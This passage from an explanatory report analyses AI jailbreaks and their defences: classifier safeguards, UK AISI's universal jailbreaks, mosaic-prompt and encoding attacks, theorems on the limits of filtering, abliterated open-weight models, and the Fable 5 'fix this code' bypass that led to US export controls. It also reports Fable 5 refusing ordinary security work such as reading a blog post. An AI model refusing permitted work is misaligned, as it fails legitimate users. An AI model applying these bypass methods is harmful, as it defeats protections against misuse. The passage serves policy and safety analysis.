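According to a footnote in the January 2026 paper, no paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but experts working outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is another reason for caution, because whether testers find a jailbreak depends partly on who they are.

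Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions in normal use, but 32% under one such attack and 49% under another.

### What the UK AI Security Institute found

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed an automated method for getting past defences of this kind using only a closed model's responses.

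In April 2026, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to the news site The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

The institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days. CNAS takes these times from Anthropic's documentation for the model. CNAS discusses both results as examples of jailbreaks becoming easier to find after the new method, but does not say that the institute used the method for either.

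Other evidence suggests that no current system is immune. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's research, Davies (2025) reported that testers had broken every leading model they examined. The benchmark organisation MLCommons tested 39 models and found none that performed as safely under jailbreak attack as in ordinary use. It also quotes a forthcoming update to an international AI standard, which states that jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented" but that providers can reduce how often they happen and how much harm they do.

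Anthropic continues to add safeguards around its models. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model released in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards for high-risk areas, including biology and cybersecurity.

### Errors, adaptation and false positives

Every defence seems to fail eventually, and CNAS traces the problem to machine learning itself. A classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless text from a limited number of examples, so it will misclassify some texts, and an attacker only has to find one of them.

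This is a good argument that errors exist, but not that they are easy to find. Anthropic found that classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger or were trained on more data or more kinds of rewritten examples. Combining defences also helps. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 19 attacks and 15 defences. No single defence was best against every attack, but well-chosen combinations made models much safer while hardly affecting their ordinary answers. The study covered only attacks made in a single message.

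A related argument is that a defence stays the same while the attacker learns from each refusal. In the February 2025 challenge, for example, the classifiers held for five days and then failed twice, counting the borderline case. Xu and colleagues add that research on defences lags behind research on attacks, partly because an attacker needs only one way through.

Adaptation also makes some test results misleading. Luo and Han gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 a set of harmful requests wrapped in role-play prompts, including DAN. The wrapped requests succeeded less often than the same requests in plain words. A provider that tested only those prompts would conclude that its model was almost perfectly safe. But an attack that disguised the request and allowed up to 36 tries succeeded on 98% of the requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4. A test against known prompts mostly measures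 whether a provider has dealt with old attacks. Testers who change their approach after each refusal act more like real attackers.

But a provider can adapt too, so the contest depends heavily on whether it notices an attack and how fast it then responds.

The provider also has to limit false positives. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, most of the blocked requests can be harmless. Suppose 10 requests in a million are real attempts to get weapons information. A system that blocks 0.05% of requests would block 500 of that million. Even if those 500 include all 10 attacks, the other 490 are harmless.

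Better training can improve this trade-off. After the 2025 human test, Anthropic applied its improved method to the same weapons categories. The new classifiers stopped more of the recorded attacks than the prototype had, while wrongly refusing about 1.74% of traffic instead of the prototype's 44%. But the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new version, so the comparison is biased in its favour.

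Better training helps less in computer security, where a prompt rarely shows whether a client has authorised the work. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5's safeguards block penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) and red-teaming.

### Splitting a task into harmless parts

An attacker can also avoid asking for anything forbidden. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a "mosaic prompt", in which the user divides a harmful task into individually harmless parts, asks for each in a separate conversation and combines the answers. The paper's example is ransomware, which contains functions that ordinary programs also use. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time could judge every request correctly and still fail to prevent the result.

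Even a system that allowed only two different replies could leak a forbidden text. If the model could follow the necessary instructions, the user could extract the text one binary digit at a time, with one reply standing for 0 and the other for 1. To block this at the output, the system would have to give the same reply to every prompt.

Glukhov and colleagues note that the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone assembling a dangerous text from single letters, for example, would already have to know the text. The method therefore helps people with some expertise more than the beginners whom weapons safeguards are mainly meant to stop. A model might supply the missing plan, but a request for it is easier to recognise as harmful than a request for one ordinary part.

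A provider could look for patterns across all of an account's conversations, but an attacker could then spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of expecting a better text classifier to solve it.

### What the formal results prove

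Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a complete defence is impossible. Their theorems rest on quite different assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyse the model without any classifiers around it. They treat its output as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

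P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes α, the initial weight of the bad component, very small. But a prompt changes the weights. Each sentence that is typical of the bad component shifts weight towards it, much as new evidence makes a hypothesis more probable. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of the following length, in sentences, is enough to make the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋:

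(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here β measures how different the two components are, and ε is how close the attacker wants to get to the bad component's behaviour. Because α appears inside a logarithm, reducing it makes the required prompt only slightly longer. If training makes the bad component a million times rarer, the prompt grows by 13.8/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama models, so the increase would be fewer than three sentences.

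The theorem assumes that the model divides into two such components and that the bad one stays bad whatever the prompt. It does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, so that α is zero. Wolf and colleagues also note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model. Their experiments used traits such as agreeableness, not dangerous knowledge. The prompts in their proof consist of text that exhibits the bad behaviour, which a separate input classifier would have a fair chance of catching.

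In their study of filters, Glukhov and colleagues show a limit on any output filter that judges text by its meaning. For any forbidden text y and any permitted text x, some reversible code turns y into x. If the user might know that code, a filter that sees only x can never rule out that it is y in disguise, so it would have to block everything to be certain of stopping y.

The theorem assumes that the model can apply any code exactly, which the models of 2023 often could not, and that the filter sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues leave out filters that use the model's internal numbers, and say the result does not cover filters that consider prompts and outputs together. Anthropic's 2026 system uses both kinds of filter. The disguised replies that defeated the company's 2025 output classifier were a practical example of the theorem, but the exchange classifier falls outside the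 theorem because it also reads the prompt.

Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, has also been applied to prompts and replies that contain programs. It implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, so strictly it does not apply to real computers. Detecting malware is also hard in practice, but antivirus software is still useful.

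The most recent result, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed, long amount of computing to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. A powerful model can solve the puzzle and then follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve it in time or distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

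The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is realistic. Anthropic's 2026 system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a classifier trained from the smaller Haiku 4.5, and a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need safeguards. The other assumptions, that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts are varied enough for harmful ones to blend in, are more demanding. The proof also uses a specially constructed model, so it shows that a fast prompt filter cannot protect some models, but not that Claude or GPT is one of them.

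Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even those with more computing power than the model. Here they assume that harm is difficult to recognise from the text, as it might be in a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They accept that filtering outputs is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a weapon are probably closer to being easy to recognise, at least when the model writes them in plain language.

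They acknowledge that the models in their proofs are contrived, but argue that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They conclude that no filter outside a model can guarantee safety. A probe that reads the model's activations is not outside it in this sense, so the theorems neither rule out a defence based partly on probes nor show that one would work.

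### What an imperfect defence is worth

None of these theorems establishes how much time or money it would take to break a particular commercial system. For a provider, that may matter more than whether a jailbreak exists, because a defence can be worth using even if it can be broken.

There is good evidence that providers can make their models harder to jailbreak. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Testers needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that work on defences against a particular danger is effective. The models' general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack, and better protection came from engineering work.

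Partial protection is also more useful when a task has many steps. Anthropic illustrates this with the most successful participant in its first 2025 test, who got detailed answers to six out of ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all the answers for ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. An attacker could try again or fill the gaps from other sources, so the protection would be smaller than this suggests. But someone without training would struggle to tell which answers were wrong.

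The weakness in this reply is that a jailbreak may have to be found only once. If a specialist spends 30 hours finding a universal jailbreak and then posts it online, everyone else can use it in minutes. Seven hours is also little work for a government or a well-funded criminal group. So the value of a hard-to-break defence depends on how quickly the provider can find and block a jailbreak once it starts to spread.

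Hardening helps providers catch attackers. Testers made about 198,000 attempts in all on the final 2026 system and found only one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. An attacker who needed anywhere near that many attempts would probably trigger the classifiers repeatedly, giving the provider a chance to close the account and keep a record of what happened.

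## Open-weight models: when the user controls the safeguards

Once a model's weights (its trained parameters) are published, the developer has no account to ban and no log to inspect, and users can switch off any classifier. Users can also remove the model's refusals by training it further or editing the weights.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models. An automatic grader scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. The researchers counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. For every model, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, at least one alteration pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. All 21 models were small, with at most about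 8 billion parameters.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a provider who releases a model's weights permanently loses control of it. The provider of a closed model can fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The same openness lets users keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change. Some safety research also needs access to the weights.

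### The briefings in Congress

Members of the US House of Representatives tried out models without safeguards on 22 April 2026. The presenters came from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security funds. Someone had already altered the models so that their refusal mechanism no longer worked, so nobody needed a clever prompt. NCITE calls the models "abliterated", though the press described them as "jailbroken".

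The session was closed to the public. The fullest account is a Politico article that the House Homeland Security Committee reprinted as *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). The presenters used American and foreign models, whose names they concealed. NCITE gave reporters research in which users asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE's own account (2026) quotes Andy Ogles, chair of the cyber subcommittee, who was struck by how easy most of the tools were to obtain.

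Politico described the April briefing as open to all House members, but NCITE (2026) later said it was a session for the 33-member committee and led to an invitation to present to all of Congress. NCITE did so on 1 September, when it said that more than 5,000 abliterated models existed, up from none in 2023, and that even the police could not trace their use. That last claim is fair for remote monitoring, but police who seize a computer might still find the model and saved conversations on it.

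The briefings were good evidence that altered models comply and are easy to get. They were much weaker evidence that these models make users more capable, because neither the Politico article nor NCITE's accounts mention anyone checking whether the answers were correct or went beyond what an ordinary search would find. Hossain and colleagues found that heavy alteration can produce a model that agrees to everything but has lost much of its ability.

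Some companies openly sell models without many of the usual safeguards. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a startup in Palo Alto, California, had launched such a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are now months, not years, behind closed ones, so a ban on jailbreaking closed services might keep the most dangerous abilities out of reach only briefly.

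*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) examines the best open-weight models available on 3 December 2026 and identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. The leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, using a different index.

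Open-weight models are further behind in computer security. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. AISI had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the October figure doesn't mean the gap widened again.

A perfectly enforced ban on jailbreaking closed services would therefore delay access to a new ability by roughly three to seven months, if recent gaps persist. AISI considers such a delay useful, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use the time to prepare. But the ban would not affect tasks that open-weight models can already handle. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000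 per release.

AISI's tests also suggest that many users of these models would have little need for an altered version. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

### Senator Hawley's bill

One response is to make the copies illegal. On 29 January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, presented the bill as a way to protect American economic superiority. The bill was about China, and its import ban did not distinguish between models with and without safeguards.

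The bill would have banned the import of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after it became law. It would also have banned AI exports to China and joint research with Chinese universities, companies and laboratories. Organisations that broke the research ban could have been fined up to $100 million, and individuals up to $1 million.

404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* reported that someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine, or both. The bill's import section does not itself state the 20-year term, but borrows its criminal penalties from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For those penalties to apply, a person had to act "willfully", which is stricter than "knowingly" because in criminal law it usually means knowing that the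 conduct is unlawful. Civil penalties did not require willfulness.

The report also assumed that downloading a file counts as importing it. This is a natural reading, but the bill's general definitions cover "export" and not "importation", and the bill left the details to Commerce Department regulations. Someone who downloaded a model during the first 180 days would have imported it lawfully. If that person then put it on an American server, later downloads from that server might not have been imports.

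The most damaging objection was that the bill was too broad. Its definition of AI included any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions" or "collect data or observations". Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that this covered all software. Chinese engineers have contributed code to PyTorch and NumPy, which AI developers everywhere use, so an American company could hardly have been sure it was importing nothing Chinese. The export ban raised a similar problem for researchers who publish their code, since anyone in China could download it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told 404 Media that the bill threatened online speech and the freedom of scientific inquiry.

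Gupta and Reddie also doubted that the government could enforce it. They described the Justice and Commerce Department teams that would have to monitor compliance as threadbare. A narrower definition would have answered many of the other objections, but not this one. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but people can copy a model's files from one private computer to another.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. *Bill Texts*, from the legislation tracker LegiScan, lists no amendments or later action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

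The bill would have been a poor measure against jailbreaking. A student who downloaded DeepSeek to summarise articles could have committed a crime, while someone who removed the refusals from an American model would not have broken the import ban.

### The debate in 2026

The idea of banning Chinese AI models returned in July 2026 after the launch of Kimi K3. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Microsoft organised an open letter defending open-weight models, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that signed it. The letter argued that closed models are not inherently safe either, since people can breach or misuse them.

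Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, also opposed banning American businesses from using open-weight models. It thinks these models may carry more risk than closed ones, but argued that the ban would restrict the wrong users, because the people likely to launch cyberattacks or biological attacks are mostly not legitimate American businesses.

By September, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". In November the administration was considering a milder rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, gives some idea of what a ban would now disrupt. Airbnb uses a Chinese model in customer service, a US government website had used one, and the three most-used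 models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If developers can't stop users from removing refusals, they can try to make sure that the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by filtering a model's training text. Their filter had two stages. A list of keywords first picked out documents that might concern biological threats, about 8% of the total, and a small classifier then selected which of those to remove. In a stricter version, they removed every document the keywords picked out. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

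The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects and badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text. The models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the models originally. A skilled group with the right texts could do that much training and then share the retrained model.

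Another weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool or receives in the prompt. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined such information with further training. The experiments also used models of 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

Some evidence suggests that the method also works for larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied it to models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in the larger models, which had up to 3 billion parameters.

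Filtering training data works best when the dangerous facts are specialised and most users never need them. Computer security is harder to filter because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming, and few people would want a model that had never learned to program.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

The alternative is to train the model normally, then try to make its safeguards permanent or erase the dangerous knowledge. These defences have a poor record. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often reported resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, but that the best defences withstood only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

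*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tried to improve on this by first locating where the model holds the unwanted knowledge. In four experiments, this gave no clear advantage over untargeted edits. The paper concludes that erasure after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Part of the difficulty is that ordinary training scatters related knowledge across the model.

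*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a collaboration that included AE Studio and Anthropic, deals with the scattering of knowledge during training. The method directs what the model learns about a chosen dual-use subject into a separate module, which the developer can later remove. The developer could keep the complete model for approved customers and publish a version without the module. This removal held up better against hostile retraining than erasing the knowledge after training did. Like filtering, though, the method can't help with models that are already public.

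Both methods also depend on the developer choosing to use them, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Anthropic wants governments to require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Testing before release makes sense because release is irreversible, but Anthropic accepts that the rule would have to be global and have China's agreement.

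### Licences and hosting sites

A developer can publish a model under a licence that forbids harmful uses or the removal of safeguards. The licence gives law-abiding companies a reason to comply, and the developer grounds to ask a website to take down an altered copy. But it is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime, and re-uploaded copies of the model often omit the licence. A developer that forbids particular uses also can't call its model open source under the standard definition, which, as Mozilla's report notes, does not allow a licence to discriminate against fields of endeavour.

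Hosting sites are a more promising target for regulation. Most people download open-weight models from these sites, and a government can identify and regulate them much more easily than it can find millions of private copies. It could require the sites to remove models that their uploaders advertise as never refusing requests, or to record who downloads the most capable ones. That would probably deter casual users, and it would address the easy access that struck Ogles.

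The evidence for such duties is indirect, and they would have obvious gaps. Uploaders could stop advertising what they had done, or move to foreign sites and file-sharing networks. Sites could test models themselves, but Hossain and colleagues note that even harmless retraining can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Many companies retrain models. Thomson Reuters, for example, told Reuters that it had "substantially retrained" a Chinese model to meet its standards. A rule against hosting any model with weakened refusals could catch developers who weakened them by accident.

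Services that rent out computing power are another possible point of control, since the largest models need more hardware than most people own. But controls there would also work only temporarily. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best AI systems by a year or less.

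## Claude Fable 5: a government acts on a reported jailbreak

A government that wants to restrict a closed model has one company to deal with. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models after officials heard about a jailbreak. According to CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

### One model in two versions

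Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, three days earlier, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies use Anthropic's models to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Fable 5 kept the safeguards and was open to everyone. Anthropic considered the underlying model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release, and the safeguards were meant to stop the public from using them.

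Before the launch, Anthropic ran a reward programme in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing attack code and avoiding detection. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic said at launch that it probably couldn't rule out such jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

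Anthropic reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions, but people who work in security ran into them much more often. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a research head at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 rejected any request even loosely related to security, including one to read a blog post. Another specialist found that the words "write secure code" were enough to trigger a block.

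### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 that week. They found a way to prompt it to identify vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings.

According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of the finding almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was handling the government's response to Mythos because AI-driven cyberattacks threatened banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

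The two sides describe the next day differently. In *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. The restriction on foreign nationals relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. This restriction also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check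 its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

The order applied to the provider, not to anyone who had jailbroken the model. According to CNAS, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it.

The order also covered Mythos 5, which made little sense as a response to the jailbreak alone, because Mythos 5's users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. The jailbreak probably set off the order, but press reports suggest there may have been other motives. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to fears that an organisation with Chinese links had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111,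 and that one was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic and the administration had also been in a bitter dispute over military uses of Claude.

### Two accounts of the same bypass

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account in a post on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had got past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks added that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

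Officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt that they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). In that account, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough.

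Anthropic had already responded on 12 June, the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed, the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading company could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

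These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the underlying disagreement was over how dangerous the bypass was. Amodei could have declined to withdraw the model because he thought the problem was trivial, and officials who thought it was serious could reasonably have called that a refusal.

Anthropic later tested this by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

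This is good evidence that the answers Amazon's researchers obtained were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence that the technique was not dangerous. Fable 5 is much better than Haiku 4.5 at finding vulnerabilities, so the same prompt, used on code with undiscovered flaws, might have produced something that Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but the comparison it describes covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Officials spoke of a dangerous cyber capability without publicly showing that the technique had produced one.

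### "Fix this code"

The most detailed description of the technique comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the first programmes that paid outsiders to report flaws to Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked her to assess the report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

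In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

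The result probably looked alarming because of those scripts. To check a repair, a programmer can write a test that triggers the flaw in the old code, then confirm that it no longer does so in the new code. The same test shows an attacker how to trigger the flaw on any unrepaired system. So a script that Moussouris describes as a patch test could also demonstrate an exploit.

Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. She argues that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, and that no one could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order.

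Whether the technique was a jailbreak depends on the definition. Fable 5 refused one request but answered another that revealed much the same information, which looks like a jailbreak. But if a jailbreak has to produce an answer that the provider meant to block, the case is doubtful, because Anthropic does not want to stop people from fixing ordinary bugs. Anthropic classes the technique as a minor jailbreak that reached behaviour the company was blocking only out of caution.

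The user's intention can't be used to identify a jailbreak, because it doesn't show in the prompt. The Amazon researchers typed "fix this code" after a refusal to see whether they could get round it. Programmers type much the same thing every day because their code is broken.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's explanation relies on its safety margin, the range of requests it blocks even though they are probably harmless. If the classifier's cut-off were exactly where requests become dangerous, any small error would let a dangerous request through. Anthropic therefore sets the cut-off well within the range of harmless requests. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

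The margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. A user who gets slightly past the cut-off reaches only material that is probably harmless, and has to get much further to reach anything dangerous.

Anthropic published a fuller list of what the classifiers are supposed to block after Fable 5 returned, with examples for each of its four categories of cybersecurity request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
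|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, sending stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
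| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities | Allow, apart from occasional errors |

The same benign-looking request, "Fix this code", can lead to answers with different levels of risk. The answer is benign or low-risk if the code contains a known flaw, but high-risk if it contains a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. A classifier would have to judge how difficult the flaw was to find and whether a competitor's model could have found it. The correct classification could also change whenever another company released a better model.

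A wide margin blocks more harmless answers, which creates more opportunities for someone to get past the block and truthfully report a jailbreak. The other models that Anthropic tested found the same flaws without a bypass, and the order did not apply to them. If a government reacts to jailbreaks without asking what they unlock, it gives providers a reason to block less.

### The fix and the return

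By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington to meet officials. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department's letter credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

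Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only that one known technique, so it does not show how the classifier would perform against a differently worded prompt from someone trying to defeat it.

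When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. So a user might still get much the same answer from a weaker model. For the flaws that Amazon's researchers used, the fix can't have improved security much. The fix would matter more if someone used the technique on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so nobody outside the company can weigh the extra false positives against the 99% figure. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but the extra false positives support her second prediction.

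Anthropic has since reduced false positives in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. For security work, Anthropic has relied more on checking who the user is. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes expanding a programme that reduces safeguards for vetted defenders. Vetting addresses the problem that Anthropic can't tell from a prompt who is asking, but only for people willing to be vetted.

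The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department issued its order.

### A scale for jailbreaks

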